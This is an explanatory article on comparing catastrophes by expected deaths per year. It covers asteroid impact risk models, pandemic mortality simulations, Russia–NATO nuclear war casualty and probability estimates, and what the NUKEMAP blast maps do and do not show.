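# Comparing catastrophes by expected deaths, and what nuclear blast maps can and cannot show

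## Probability, deaths and explosive energy

Scientists and governments compare catastrophes as different as earthquakes, asteroid impacts, pandemics, reactor accidents and nuclear wars because money spent on preventing one cannot be spent on preventing another. They usually compare the average number of deaths each causes per year over a very long time. For explosive events, they often also give the energy of the explosion, which scientists and journalists like to express as a multiple of the energy of the atomic bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima in August 1945. Websites such as NUKEMAP use that energy to draw coloured rings on a city map.

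Three quantities lie behind these figures: how often an event happens, how many people it kills and, for explosions, how much energy it releases.

### Hazard, risk and expected deaths per year

A hazard is something that can cause harm. The official United Nations definition, in *Hazard* by the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), covers processes, phenomena and human activities that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption, but it excludes armed conflict. A ranking that compares nuclear war with earthquakes needs a broader definition that includes nuclear weapons as well as active faults.

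Risk combines a hazard's possible consequences with how likely they are. In PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a United Nations guide, risk is the likelihood of death, injury or destruction within a given period, and it depends on the people and property exposed as well as on the hazard. A violent earthquake poses almost no risk to life under an empty desert but a great deal under a city of old brick houses.

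The physicist Mark Boslough (2019), in *Uncertainty and Risk at the Catastrophe Threshold*, illustrates the point with three revolvers, one of which a person has to fire. A gun with all six chambers full points at the person's phone, one with three rounds points at their foot, and one with a single round points at their head. Someone who considered only the probability of a shot would choose the gun with one round, since it fires one time in six and the others fire half the time or always. Hardly anyone would choose it, because the shot would be fatal. In a second version, all three triggers are pulled at once. Boslough considers this closer to real life, where people face many independent dangers at the same time. The total risk is then the sum, over the three guns, of the probability of each shot times the harm it would do.

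Expected deaths per year are that sum with deaths as the measure of harm. For every kind of event that could happen, one multiplies the number of times it happens per year by the number of people it kills, and then adds up the results:

expected deaths per year = (frequency 1 × deaths 1) + (frequency 2 × deaths 2) + …

Suppose an event happens about once in a million years and kills 100 million people. Its chance in any one year is one in a million, and a millionth of 100 million is 100, so it causes an average of 100 deaths a year. Suppose a smaller version of the event also happens about once in a thousand years and kills 10,000 people. That adds an average of 10 deaths a year, for a total of 110.

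The yearly average may not resemble any actual year. On average, the large event kills 100 million people in one year out of a million and nobody in the other 999,999. A historian with complete records for the past ten centuries would most likely find no such event and might reasonably put its toll at zero.

In probability theory, the expected value of a quantity is its long-run average, whether or not anybody expects to see that value. Boslough uses "expected" in its everyday sense when he correctly writes that the expected number of deaths per year from asteroids is zero, although the long-term average is much greater.

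"Once in a million years" is an average rate. For events that arrive at random, as asteroid impacts do, the chance is one in a million every year, no matter how long ago the last one happened.

Disasters destroy houses, harvests and livelihoods as well as lives, but people who work on planetary defence, the effort to protect the Earth from asteroids and comets, use average deaths per year as a stand-in for the whole loss. Boslough explains that analysts cannot agree on a value for the full loss. Buildings and roads are fairly easy to price because they have a replacement cost, but lives, ecosystems and historic cities have no price that everyone accepts, and nobody can predict the famines, migrations or wars that might follow a very large disaster. Planetary defence analysts find average deaths comparatively easy to estimate, and the measure counts every life equally, whatever the person's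 country or income.

### Yield, overpressure and airburst

The yield of an explosion is the energy it releases, expressed as the weight of TNT, a common military explosive, that would release the same amount. A kiloton (kt) is 10¹² calories, or about 4.2 trillion joules, which is roughly the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. A megaton (Mt) is a thousand kilotons. Samuel Glasstone and Philip Dolan, who compiled the US government's handbook on the effects of nuclear weapons, give these definitions in a glossary that also appears in *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 report by the US Office of Technology Assessment.

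Explosive yields are usually compared with that of the Hiroshima bomb, about 15 kt. Physicists estimated this figure from several lines of evidence, which are brought together in *Yields of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki nuclear explosions*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory report. Comparing the burns and blast damage in the two cities gives about 15 kt for Hiroshima, as do the gamma-ray doses and the radioactivity that the bomb's neutrons produced in sulphur. Pressure records from canisters dropped by parachute give a slightly higher yield, between 16 and 17 kt. The report's best estimate is 15 kt, with an error of at most 20 percent (12 to 18 kt). In 2003 a joint US–Japanese group that recalculated the survivors' radiation doses raised the figure to 16 kt, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *DS02* (2014). The older figure remains the common reference, and the extra kiloton hardly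 matters in comparisons with bombs or asteroids hundreds of times more powerful.

Yield describes the explosion at its source, not its effects on a building or person some distance away. A nuclear explosion gives off intense heat and harmful radiation and drives a blast wave through the air. Overpressure measures the wave's strength at a given place. It is the amount by which air pressure rises above normal, in pounds per square inch (psi). Peak overpressure, the highest value at that place, usually occurs when the wave arrives. It depends on the yield, the distance from the explosion and the medium through which the wave travels.

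Normal air pressure at sea level is a little under 15 psi, so an overpressure of 5 psi raises it by only about a third. But that puts about 12,000 pounds of force on an ordinary door, which has a surface of some 2,400 square inches, until air gets in behind the door and evens out the pressure.

An airburst is an explosion above the ground. The height at which a bomb explodes can be chosen, and Glasstone and Dolan use "optimum height of burst" for the height that spreads a desired effect over the largest possible area. The Hiroshima bomb exploded at about 600 metres. Asteroids also cause airbursts when they hit the atmosphere so fast that they break apart before reaching the ground.

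The best-documented case happened over Chelyabinsk, Russia, on 15 February 2013. NASA puts the energy at 440,000 tons of TNT and the height at 14 miles, or about 23 kilometres. *Small Near-Earth Asteroids as a Source of Meteorites* (2015) gives a slightly higher energy, about 500,000 tons, from an object some 19 metres across, and places the source of the blast wave 25 to 35 kilometres up. The explosion blew out windows over 200 square miles, brought down one roof and injured more than 1,600 people, mostly through broken glass, but killed nobody. The Hiroshima bomb killed tens of thousands of people with about a thirtieth of the energy. Much of the difference is due to height, since the Chelyabinsk blast wave had to travel about forty times as far to reach anyone and weakened on the way.

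### NUKEMAP

The best-known tool for showing yield on a map is NUKEMAP, a free website that Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, launched on 3 February 2012 while working at the American Institute of Physics. In *Presenting NUKEMAP*, Wellerstein (2012) writes that he made the first version in a few days because he was dissatisfied with the existing online calculators, and that the idea came from maps he had drawn for his students. One showed a bomb like the one that destroyed Nagasaki falling on central Boston, where the worst damage stayed close to the city centre. Another, which he says always made the students gasp, showed the first American hydrogen bomb in the same spot, setting houses on fire as far out as the town of Concord.

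*NUKEMAP* (Wellerstein, 2012) shows a street map with a marker on it, usually over a large city near the visitor. The visitor drags the marker to a target, enters a yield or picks a historical weapon from a menu, chooses an airburst or a ground-level explosion, and clicks "Detonate". Coloured rings around the marker then show how far each effect reaches, including the fireball, a certain overpressure, a dose of radiation, and heat strong enough to cause third-degree burns. The site labels the damage as light at 1 psi, medium at 5 psi and heavy at 20 psi. Since July 2013, visitors have also been able to request an estimate of deaths and injuries, and the area under fallout, the radioactive particles that come down from the explosion's cloud.

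The yields in NUKEMAP's menu range from 20 tons, for the Davy Crockett, an American battlefield weapon, to 100 Mt, five million times as much, for a Soviet design that was tested only at half strength. The largest American test, Castle Bravo in 1954, reached 15 Mt, a thousand times the yield at Hiroshima.

Wellerstein explains in *Frequently Asked Questions about the NUKEMAP* that he made the map because most people have a poor sense of what a nuclear weapon can do, even though these weapons are often in the news. Some think a nuclear weapon destroys everything in the world at once, and others think it is not very different from a conventional bomb. He places the truth in between and hopes people will grasp the scale of these weapons more easily when they see the effects on places they know. He does not intend the map to carry a simple political message. He offers it for education and asks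 people not to use it for emergency planning.

NUKEMAP reached far more people than Wellerstein's students. In *So Long, Mom, I'm Off to Drop the Bomb*, his WMD Junction article on its public use, he reports more than 100,000 visitors on the busiest day of February 2012. By June 2019, over 20 million people had used it.

### An average and a ring

A ring on a nuclear blast map shows how far a given effect, such as 5 psi of overpressure, would reach if a bomb of a chosen yield exploded at a chosen height and place. The ring and NUKEMAP's estimate of deaths are both calculated as if the explosion happens, so they would be the same whether the chance of the attack were one in two or one in a billion. To get from a ring to expected deaths per year, someone has to count the people inside it, estimate what share of them would die, and estimate how often such an explosion happens. That last estimate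 doesn't depend on the physics of blast waves, and it is by far the hardest to make for nuclear war.

An expected-deaths figure is the probability of an event multiplied by the number of deaths it would cause, so readers can't recover either number from the figure alone. The three hypothetical hazards in this table each kill an average of 100 people a year.

| How often it happens | Deaths each time | Average deaths per year | Chance of at least one in an 80-year life |
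|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | 100 | 100 | Certain |
| About once in 100 years | 10,000 | 100 | About 55 percent |
| About once in a million years | 100 million | 100 | About 1 in 12,500 |

The last column comes from a standard formula. If an event occurs at random with an average frequency of *f* per year, the chance of at least one in *T* years is 1 − e^(−*fT*). For the rarest hazard, *fT* is 80 divided by a million, or 0.00008, and for numbers that small the formula gives almost exactly *fT*.

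The three hazards rank equally by expected deaths, but someone who lives to 80 would see the yearly one kill 80 times. They would have slightly better than even odds of seeing the one that kills 10,000, and would almost certainly never see the one that kills 100 million.

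## How an expected-deaths figure is calculated: asteroid impacts

An expected-deaths figure for asteroids combines two curves. One shows how often asteroids of each size hit the Earth. The other, called the kill curve, shows the average number of people an impact of each size would kill. That average covers every place the asteroid might hit, and most of those places are empty. In simulations for a 2003 NASA study, three quarters of all impacts killed nobody, according to *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), the National Research Council's review of the American search for dangerous asteroids.

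Analysts sort asteroids into size bins and take the usual sum of frequency times deaths over the bins:

expected deaths per year = Σ fᵢ × Kᵢ

Here fᵢ is the number of impacts per year in bin *i*, and Kᵢ is the value of the kill curve for that bin. Asteroid size varies continuously, so the exact calculation is an integral over all sizes, but analysts use bins in practice, as Boslough explains. The round numbers in this example are illustrative.

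| Asteroid diameter | How often | Average deaths per impact | Average deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–300 m | Once in 1,000 years | 10,000 | 10 |
| 300 m–1 km | Once in 100,000 years | 2 million | 20 |
| 1–5 km | Once in 1 million years | 1.5 billion | 1,500 |
| Over 5 km | Once in 50 million years | 5 billion | 100 |
| Total | | | 1,630 |

Asteroids of 1 to 5 km account for 1,500 of the 1,630 expected deaths, although they hit only a thousandth as often as those in the smallest bin. An error in that row therefore changes the total by nearly the same proportion. If such an impact killed 500 million people instead of 1.5 billion, the total would fall to 630.

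### How often asteroids hit

People have observed too few large impacts to calculate their rate directly, so astronomers estimate it from craters on the Moon and from the number of near-Earth objects. These are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to the Earth.

In 2009 the astronomer Alan Harris estimated that about 940 near-Earth objects are larger than 1 km. On average, each has about a 1.6 in a billion chance of hitting the Earth in a given year. Multiplying the two gives 1.5 impacts per million years, or one every 670,000 years, close to the 700,000 years in the National Research Council's table. The table also lists impacts by a 50-metre object about every 2,000 years, a 300-metre object every 100,000 years and a 10-kilometre object every 100 million years.

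These intervals cover objects of the stated size or larger, so the rate for a bin is the difference between the rates at its two edges. Objects over 5 km hit only about once in 30 million years, so subtracting them hardly changes the rate for the bin from 1 to 5 km.

Estimating the energy of an impact from a count of asteroids takes more assumptions. A telescope records brightness, and a small pale asteroid can look as bright as a large dark one, so analysts assume a typical reflectivity to get the diameter. They then assume a density (2.5 grams per cubic centimetre) and a speed (20 km a second) to get the energy. The committee's table lists about 10 Mt for a 50-metre object and 100,000 Mt for a 1-kilometre one.

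### Chapman and Morrison's kill curve

In 1994 the planetary scientists Clark Chapman and David Morrison published in *Nature* what Boslough regards as the first comprehensive risk assessment for asteroids and comets. *The Impact Hazard* (Morrison, Chapman and Slovic, 1993), a book chapter they wrote with the psychologist Paul Slovic, goes through the arithmetic. It starts with impacts too small to affect the whole planet and treats them like nuclear explosions without the radioactivity.

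In nuclear tests, the area of destruction grew roughly as the yield to the power 2/3, so a thousand times the energy destroys a hundred times the area. To fix the scale, they used the Tunguska event of 1908, when an asteroid or comet exploded over Siberia with an energy they put at 10 to 20 Mt and flattened about 1,000 square kilometres of forest. They assumed that a blast strong enough to fell trees would also destroy many buildings, and they took the whole area as the zone of death:

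area in hectares = 10,000 × Y^(2/3), with the yield Y in megatons

Multiplying by an average of 0.2 people per hectare of land gives the kill curve for smaller impacts:

deaths = 2,000 × Y^(2/3)

This formula gives about 14,000 expected deaths for an explosion like Tunguska and about a million for a 10,000 Mt impact. Neither number describes a typical case. Most explosions like Tunguska would kill almost nobody, as in 1908, but a rare one over a city would kill far more than 14,000.

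For an impact of 1 million Mt, the formula gives 20 million direct deaths. Chapman and Morrison argued that far more people would starve. A large enough impact throws fine dust into the stratosphere, where it blocks sunlight and cools the surface. A drop of a few degrees over many months would ruin harvests around the world, and few countries store a year's food. The catastrophe threshold is the impact size at which this begins to happen, which Chapman and Morrison put at an asteroid about 1.5 km across.

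They defined a global catastrophe as an impact that kills more than a quarter of humanity, and used 1.5 billion deaths in their calculation. That number is an assumption, not the result of a model of farming or famine, and it raises the kill curve at the threshold from tens of millions of deaths to more than a billion.

With the threshold at 500,000 Mt, Morrison and colleagues expected one such impact about every 500,000 years. Dividing 1.5 billion deaths by 500,000 years gives 3,000 deaths a year. The other bins in their calculation add little to this figure.

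| Type of impact | Energy | Diameter | Average deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-up high in the atmosphere | Under 10 Mt | Under 50 m | Under 1 |
| Similar to Tunguska | 10–2,000 Mt | 50–300 m | 20 |
| Larger, on land | 2,000–500,000 Mt | 300 m–2 km | 30 |
| Larger, in the ocean | 2,000–500,000 Mt | 300 m–2 km | 300 (very uncertain) |
| Above the catastrophe threshold | 500,000–10 million Mt | 2–4 km | 3,000 |
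| Mass extinction | Over 10 million Mt | Over 4 km | Under 300 |

The ocean figure is high because a tsunami can drown people on coasts a thousand kilometres away. A mass-extinction impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs would kill nearly everyone, but it happens on average once per 100 million years, so it adds only about 50 deaths a year.

### Moving the threshold

Chapman and Morrison knew the threshold was a guess. Climate modellers had told them that an impact of 100,000 Mt might damage harvests in one region and that one of 1 million Mt would probably freeze crops worldwide. They chose a value between the two and allowed that it could be ten times too high or too low. The table's deaths per year are 1.5 billion divided by the interval between impacts. The lifetime risks come from Morrison and colleagues and include smaller impacts.

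| Threshold | Asteroid diameter | Interval between impacts | Deaths per year | Lifetime risk for one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 Mt | Just under 1 km | 100,000 years | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 500,000 Mt | 1.5–2 km | 500,000 years | 3,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 5 million Mt | Just under 4 km | Several million years | A few hundred | 1 in 100,000 |

The well-known figure of 3,000 is the middle of a range from a few hundred to 15,000. Nearly all of that spread comes from uncertainty about how large an asteroid has to be to ruin the world's harvests.

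The geological record narrows only the upper end of the range. Boslough points out that 5-kilometre asteroids hit about every 30 million years and that mass extinctions are rarer, so most such impacts can't have caused one. He still thinks an impact of that size today would kill billions. There is less evidence for smaller asteroids. The same asteroid might start vast fires or release greenhouse gases if it hit one kind of ground, but do little to the climate if it fell into deep ocean. The National Research Council's committee doubted that a well-defined threshold exists. It kept the value of 1.5 km, which was cautious because the few available modelling studies suggested 2 or 3 km.

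### How surveys lowered the figure

If nearly all the expected deaths come from the largest asteroids, the cheapest way to reduce them is to look for those asteroids first. They are also the easiest to find, because they are the brightest and there are only about a thousand of them. In 1992 astronomers had catalogued fewer than 10 percent of the near-Earth asteroids 1 km across, and at that rate finding the rest would have taken centuries. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90 percent of those over 1 km, an effort known as the Spaceguard Survey. By 2010 astronomers had found nearly 85 percent, none of which will hit the Earth in the next century, and they have since passed 90 percent.

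Analysts give an undiscovered asteroid the average chance of hitting the Earth for its population. Once astronomers know its orbit and can see that it will miss, analysts stop counting it. Each harmless discovery among the 940 large objects removes about one part in 940 of the assessed rate of large impacts. People in planetary defence say that the survey has "retired" the risk removed in this way.

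The word has caused confusion, Boslough writes, because the asteroid was never going to hit. Apart from small forces such as the push of sunlight, its path is fixed, so its true chance of hitting the Earth in the next century was always either zero or one. Only the assessed risk fell, much as a pedestrian who looks both ways learns about the traffic without changing it. If astronomers found an asteroid that was going to hit, the assessed risk would rise, and only then could anyone lower the real danger, by deflecting the asteroid or moving people out of the way.

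Surveys of this kind do little about long-period comets, which take more than 200 years to orbit the Sun and appear with at most a few years' warning. Morrison and colleagues attributed about a quarter of the total impact risk to previously unknown comets. By that estimate, about 750 of the 3,000 expected deaths a year would have remained even if astronomers had found every asteroid. The fall to about 100 depends on the 2003 NASA study's estimate that long-period comets made up less than 1 percent of the risk before the survey.

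### How Alan Harris reached 91

Harris estimated 91 deaths a year, a figure the National Research Council printed in a table beside deaths from sharks, earthquakes and tobacco. His estimate assumes that astronomers have found 85 percent of the asteroids over 1 km. With none of them found, his method gives more than 1,000 deaths a year, so the survey accounts for the drop from there to 91. The rest of the gap between 3,000 and 91 comes from different assumptions.

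One of those assumptions is the death toll at the threshold. Harris kept the threshold at 1.5 km but assumed an asteroid that size would kill 10 percent of the world's population instead of a quarter, with the share rising to 100 percent for asteroids over 10 km.

For smaller asteroids he started from the 2003 NASA study and revised it. Recent counts had found fewer asteroids between 50 and 500 metres across than the study assumed, so impacts by them might be two to three times rarer. He lowered the estimate of tsunami deaths because waves from an impact may break far offshore, at the edge of the continental shelf, though the committee warned that this reduction might not be justified. He raised the estimate of airburst deaths because simulations by Boslough and a colleague indicated that a falling asteroid carries its energy downwards and does more damage than a stationary explosion of the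 same yield. Without these revisions, the calculation has a hump of extra deaths from asteroids 300 to 400 metres across.

About 45 of the 91 deaths a year came from the undiscovered 15 percent of asteroids over 1 km, chiefly the few above the threshold, and the rest came from all the smaller asteroids. Fifteen percent of a risk above 1,000 deaths a year would be at least 150. The actual figure is lower probably because astronomers find the biggest and brightest asteroids first, so most of the missing ones were only a little over 1 km across and fell short of the threshold.

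### Simulating millions of impacts

Harris's calculation uses one typical asteroid for each size, with an average density, speed and angle of entry. Researchers have since turned to the Monte Carlo method, in which a computer draws each uncertain quantity at random from its plausible range, calculates the death toll, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of possible tolls.

Reinhardt, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Asteroid Risk Assessment*, applied the method to the next 100 years. They found that civil defence, such as evacuating people, would probably reduce casualties but not prevent them all. For impacts with global effects, they calculated only the probability, not the death toll. This avoids Chapman and Morrison's assumption but makes it impossible to calculate total expected deaths.

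In 2017 Mathias, Wheeler and Dotson, of NASA's Ames Research Center, published a more detailed model in *A Probabilistic Asteroid Impact Risk Model*. They simulated 30 million impacts by asteroids from 1.5 metres to 1.3 km across, over 90 percent of them smaller than 300 metres. For each impact, the model drew the asteroid's brightness, reflectivity, density, strength, speed, angle and place of impact at random, then tracked its descent from an altitude of 100 km. Whenever air pressure exceeded the asteroid's strength, the model split it into two fragments and a cloud of debris, and the fragments kept falling until they broke up in turn. The model took the altitude at which the asteroid lost energy fastest as the height of the explosion.

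A formula fitted to nuclear test data then gave the distance at which the blast pressure would fall to 4 psi. Using a gridded map of the world's population, the model counted everyone within that distance, or within the distance for third-degree burns if that was larger, as "affected". This assumed that survivors inside the area would roughly offset casualties outside it.

Mathias and colleagues simulated asteroid impacts and found that, for every asteroid size they examined up to 300 metres, the most likely outcome was that nobody would be affected. Using real population maps instead of spreading people evenly over the Earth left the average unchanged but made the worst cases about ten times worse. They argue that an average does not show this range, so they also calculated how large an asteroid has to be before impacts up to that size have at least a one-in-a-million chance per year of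 affecting 10,000 people or more. The threshold was 65 metres. It dropped to 20 metres when they sorted the same simulated asteroids by the diameter an astronomer would infer from brightness alone, because some asteroids that look small are really large and dark.

This version of the model left out tsunamis and global effects, so it could not replace Harris's total. The group later added both. In *Asteroid Impact Risk Across Transitional Hazard Regimes*, Wheeler, Dotson and colleagues (2023) used the fuller model on an invented asteroid, somewhere between 150 metres and 2 km across, for a planetary defence exercise. They assumed that it would hit, so the results are people affected per impact, not per year. For each simulated impact they counted only the hazard that affected the most people.

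| Hazard affecting the most people | Share of simulated impacts | Average number affected when it does | Contribution to the overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blast and heat | 52 percent | 1.1 million | 580,000 |
| Tsunami | 31 percent | 180,000 | 54,000 |
| Global effects | 6 percent | 370 million | 24 million |
| None | 11 percent | 0 | 0 |

Global effects were the main hazard in only 6 percent of the simulated impacts but accounted for nearly all of the average number of people affected. Among the impacts that did any harm, the median was 190,000 people and the average was 27 million.

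The newer model computes blast damage in far more detail than Chapman and Morrison could. *Introduction to Asteroid Impact Risk Assessment* (Wheeler, Coates and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, which replaces the single 4 psi circle with four levels of severity. These range from shattered windows, which affect 10 percent of the people in the area, to complete devastation, which affects everyone. The group published the details in *Acta Astronautica* in 2024.

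Global effects are still an assumption. The 2023 exercise drew the share of humanity affected at random from a range that depends on the impact's energy, adapted from the 2003 NASA study. The range is 0 to 30 percent of the world's population at 300,000 Mt, with a central value of 10 percent, and 10 to 50 percent at 1 million Mt. Wheeler and colleagues found that global effects begin at a diameter of about 1,000 metres and do most of the damage above about 1,300 metres, but they describe the uncertainty between 1,000 and 1,600 metres as huge. The simulations have replaced Chapman and Morrison's abrupt jump with a gradual and uncertain rise, and the average still depends mostly on the size of that rise.

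In a 2019 review, Boslough found that the recent simulation studies broadly agreed with one another. His 2024 paper, *The threat from cosmic flotsam*, gives the newest published yearly figure, an average of about 100 deaths, down from a few thousand before the surveys. He adds that better airburst simulations suggest smaller asteroids than expected could cause a global catastrophe, which may offset part of that reduction. Based on the National Research Council's impact intervals, asteroids over 600 metres hit three and a half times as often as those over 1 km, and astronomers have found a smaller share of them.

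## Estimating expected deaths from pandemics and nuclear war

Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth by counting craters and asteroids, but the historical record of pandemics is short and uneven. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed up to 5 percent of humanity, and the 2009 one killed a tiny fraction of that. Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, in 1945, when only one side had them. Pandemic estimates therefore rely on distributions fitted to past outbreaks and extended by simulation, while estimates for nuclear war depend mostly on judgement.

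### Simulating pandemics

The most direct method is to list past epidemics, fit a distribution to their sizes and frequencies, and calculate the long-run average from it. In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues (2023) accept this method for diseases that break out often but consider it misleading for rare and severe ones, because a small sample usually misses the worst events. For example, when they added more recent outbreaks of filoviruses, the family that includes Ebola and Marburg, the average of the fitted distribution rose. They suspect both that the earlier samples were too small to include the worst outbreaks and that outbreaks are becoming more severe. They found little earlier work on the rarest epidemics, and that work came from private companies and interdisciplinary teams such as Marani and colleagues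 (2021), not from mainstream public health.

A Center for Global Development working paper uses a method from the insurance industry, where analysts apply it to storms and earthquakes. To estimate frequency, the model draws new outbreaks at random from distributions fitted to history. In these distributions, the gap between influenza pandemics ranges from 5 to 135 years, and the number of new SARS-like outbreaks ranges from 0 to 4 a year. To estimate severity, the model draws the features of each outbreak, such as where it starts, how easily the virus spreads, what share of infected people it kills and how soon a vaccine arrives. It then simulates the spread of the virus through the world's population until transmission stops.

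The paper includes two of these simulations. In both, each patient infects about 1.7 others at the start. In the first, which starts in Canada, the virus kills 1.74 percent of the people it infects, and control measures reduce new infections per patient to just below one (0.99). About 690 million people catch the virus and 12 million die. In the second, which starts in Turkey, the virus kills 4.54 percent, and new infections per patient stay just above one (1.05) despite the measures. In this case, 1.8 billion people catch it and 83 million die. The second pandemic kills nearly seven times as many people because it infects about 2.6 times as many and kills about 2.6 times the share of those infected.

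Madhav and colleagues simulated 100,000 versions of next year. Across all these simulated years, respiratory viruses killed an average of 2.5 million people a year, 1.6 million from influenza and 890,000 from coronaviruses. Ebola and similar fevers added about 26,000 deaths a year, 72 percent of them in Africa.

Sorting the simulated years from worst to best shows how often the toll from respiratory viruses reaches a given level.

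| Chance in any one year | Deaths, at least |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1,400 |
| 1 in 20 | 5.6 million |
| 1 in 50 | 35 million |
| 1 in 100 | 68 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 220 million |

In nine out of ten simulated years, new outbreaks kill fewer than about 1,400 people, but the average across all simulated years is 2.5 million. Pandemics that kill more than 50 million people make up 1.4 percent of the simulated outbreaks but 68 percent of the deaths.

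The researchers put the chance of a pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19 at 2 to 3 percent a year. If that risk stays constant, the chance of at least one in the next 25 years is between 40 and 53 percent, so they reject the common description of COVID-19 as a once-in-a-century event. They measure COVID-19 by its 6.5 million reported deaths by the end of 2022. The table also includes unreported deaths, which is probably why its tolls look high by comparison.

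Madhav and colleagues call their average a lower bound because it leaves out insect-borne diseases, bacteria, viruses unknown to science, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks. It also excludes deaths after a disease becomes endemic, as influenza did after 1918.

It is less clear that the figure is too low for the viruses the researchers did include. Pandemics with more than 100 million deaths contribute 45 percent of the average, and the researchers admit that their assumptions about human behaviour may fail at that scale. Governments might react far more forcefully than the model assumes, or societies might collapse. The paper gives confidence intervals for some results, but these reflect only the random variation between sets of simulated years. The researchers published no interval for the 2.5 million figure because a narrow one would suggest a precision they do not have. Outsiders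 cannot rerun the full model because most of the code is proprietary. Six of the seven researchers worked for the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks.

### Deaths in a war between Russia and NATO

Analysts usually estimate expected deaths per year from nuclear war with a single multiplication, the chance of a war that year times the deaths if it happens. Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, estimated both factors for a war between Russia and NATO. Her estimate of the deaths appears in the think tank's *How many people would be killed as a direct result* (2019), which treats attacks on nuclear forces separately from attacks on cities.

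Rodriguez estimated deaths from attacks on nuclear forces by scaling the results of two older studies. A 2001 study estimated that 1,289 American warheads hitting Russian missile silos, bases and command centres would kill 8 to 12 million people. A 1986 study estimated that 2,839 Soviet warheads hitting American targets would kill 13 to 34 million. Because Russia now deploys far fewer warheads, she reduced the second toll in proportion, then added 22 percent for attacks on Britain and France. Her estimates average about 10 million deaths on each side.

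She was much less sure about attacks on cities. She put the chance that Russia would deliberately attack American cities at between 7 and 83 percent, and the chance that the United States would attack Russian ones at between 5 and 60 percent. To estimate deaths, she used a 2007 study of 15 kt bombs on 50 targets in each of several countries. She fitted a curve to show how the death toll falls from the most crowded target to the least, and used NUKEMAP to scale the tolls up to modern yields of 300 and 500 kt.

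Deaths per bomb fall steeply as more targets are hit. The first ten bombs on American cities would kill almost 9 million people, but those on the 241st to 250th targets would kill about 11,000. If both sides attacked cities, about 104 million people would die there. Weighting this by the chance that each side does so gives roughly 30 million. Adding deaths from attacks on nuclear forces gives a total of 51 million, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 75 million. Under more pessimistic assumptions, in which both sides aim only at cities and usually escalate to hundreds of warheads, the total is 88 million.

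Rodriguez first published an estimate of 35 million deaths and raised it to 51 million in December 2019 after readers found problems. The original model used a single average for each size of attack on cities, so it left out attacks with many hundreds of warheads. Sampling the whole range raised the total to 38 million, and a better formula for city deaths raised it to 46 million. The original model also assumed one bomb per city. Allowing for several bombs on the four largest American and five largest Russian cities added the last 5 million.

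The revised total may still count some people twice, because Rodriguez adds the deaths from strikes on military targets to the deaths from strikes on cities, and some people could be killed by either. She considered this overlap small because silos and bases are mostly far from large cities. But the 1986 study included military targets in or near Chicago and San Francisco, so the overlap may be larger than she assumed.

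### The chance of a war

Laplace's rule of succession can be used to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. If an event has not occurred in *n* years, its chance in the next year is estimated as 1/(*n* + 2). Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, applied the rule in 2022 to a nuclear war between Russia and NATO. He counted 69 years from 1953, which gives 1/71, or 1.4 percent a year and 0.12 percent a month. He then halved the monthly figure because he thinks the rule tends to overestimate. His estimate depends on two judgements, the starting year and the halving.

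Rodriguez combined historical evidence, expert opinion and forecasts to estimate the annual probability of nuclear war at 1.1 percent for any war and 0.38 percent for one between the United States and Russia. Multiplying 0.38 percent by 51 million deaths gives about 190,000 expected deaths a year, not counting deaths from famine.

In March 2022, two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, many people wondered whether to leave large cities. Samotsvety (2022) asked eight forecasters, including five of its own members, to estimate the chance that a nuclear explosion would kill a resident of London in the next month. Their combined estimate has four steps.

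| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Russia and NATO fight a nuclear war within the month | 0.067 percent |
| If so, a nuclear weapon hits central London | 18 percent |
| If so, a well-informed resident has not managed to leave | 25 percent |
| If so, that resident dies | 78 percent |
| All four | About 24 in a million |

For someone with 50 years left to live, a risk of 24 in a million shortens life by about ten hours on average. The group concluded that the disruption of leaving would be worse than that loss and advised against leaving. The third step applies only to people who follow the news closely and are able to leave. Without it, the risk is about 94 in a million, so among a million residents of central London who stayed, the expected number of deaths that month would be about 94.

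The individual forecasts ranged from 0.0001 to 112.5 in a million. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) gives slightly different end points and describes a spread of seven orders of magnitude among people with excellent track records. The combined figure depends heavily on how the forecasts are pooled. Samotsvety used the geometric mean of the odds, which a single forecast near zero can greatly reduce. The result was 3.1 in a million with all eight forecasts and 24 without the highest and lowest. An ordinary average of all eight would be at least 14 in a million, because the highest forecast alone contributes 112.5 ÷ 8.

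The nuclear expert J. Peter Scoblic (2022, *Nuclear expert comment on Samotsvety nuclear risk forecast*) called the reasoning behind the forecast questionable and gave an estimate about ten times higher. Samotsvety attributed a factor of three of the difference to his doubts that residents would get out in time, and most of the rest to how he combined earlier estimates of the chance of war. The group also thought Rodriguez's 0.38 percent a year was too high for normal times after the Cold War, because governments had learned from close calls. Its own figure for March 2022 was higher because of the war in Ukraine, and works out at 0.8 percent a year. *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a separate forecasting project, put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35 percent.

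In October 2022 Samotsvety raised its estimate of the chance that a nuclear weapon would hit London from about 0.01 percent for the next month to about 0.02 percent for the next one to three months. It also gave a 16 percent chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year. Russia did not, which was the more likely outcome under the forecast, so this tells us little about whether 16 percent was right.

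### Experts and superforecasters

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues surveyed 110 experts on nuclear policy, 41 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Superforecasters are people who have predicted world events unusually accurately in forecasting tournaments. All three groups estimated the chance that, by 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The median estimate was 5 percent among the experts, 1 percent among the superforecasters and 10 percent among the public.

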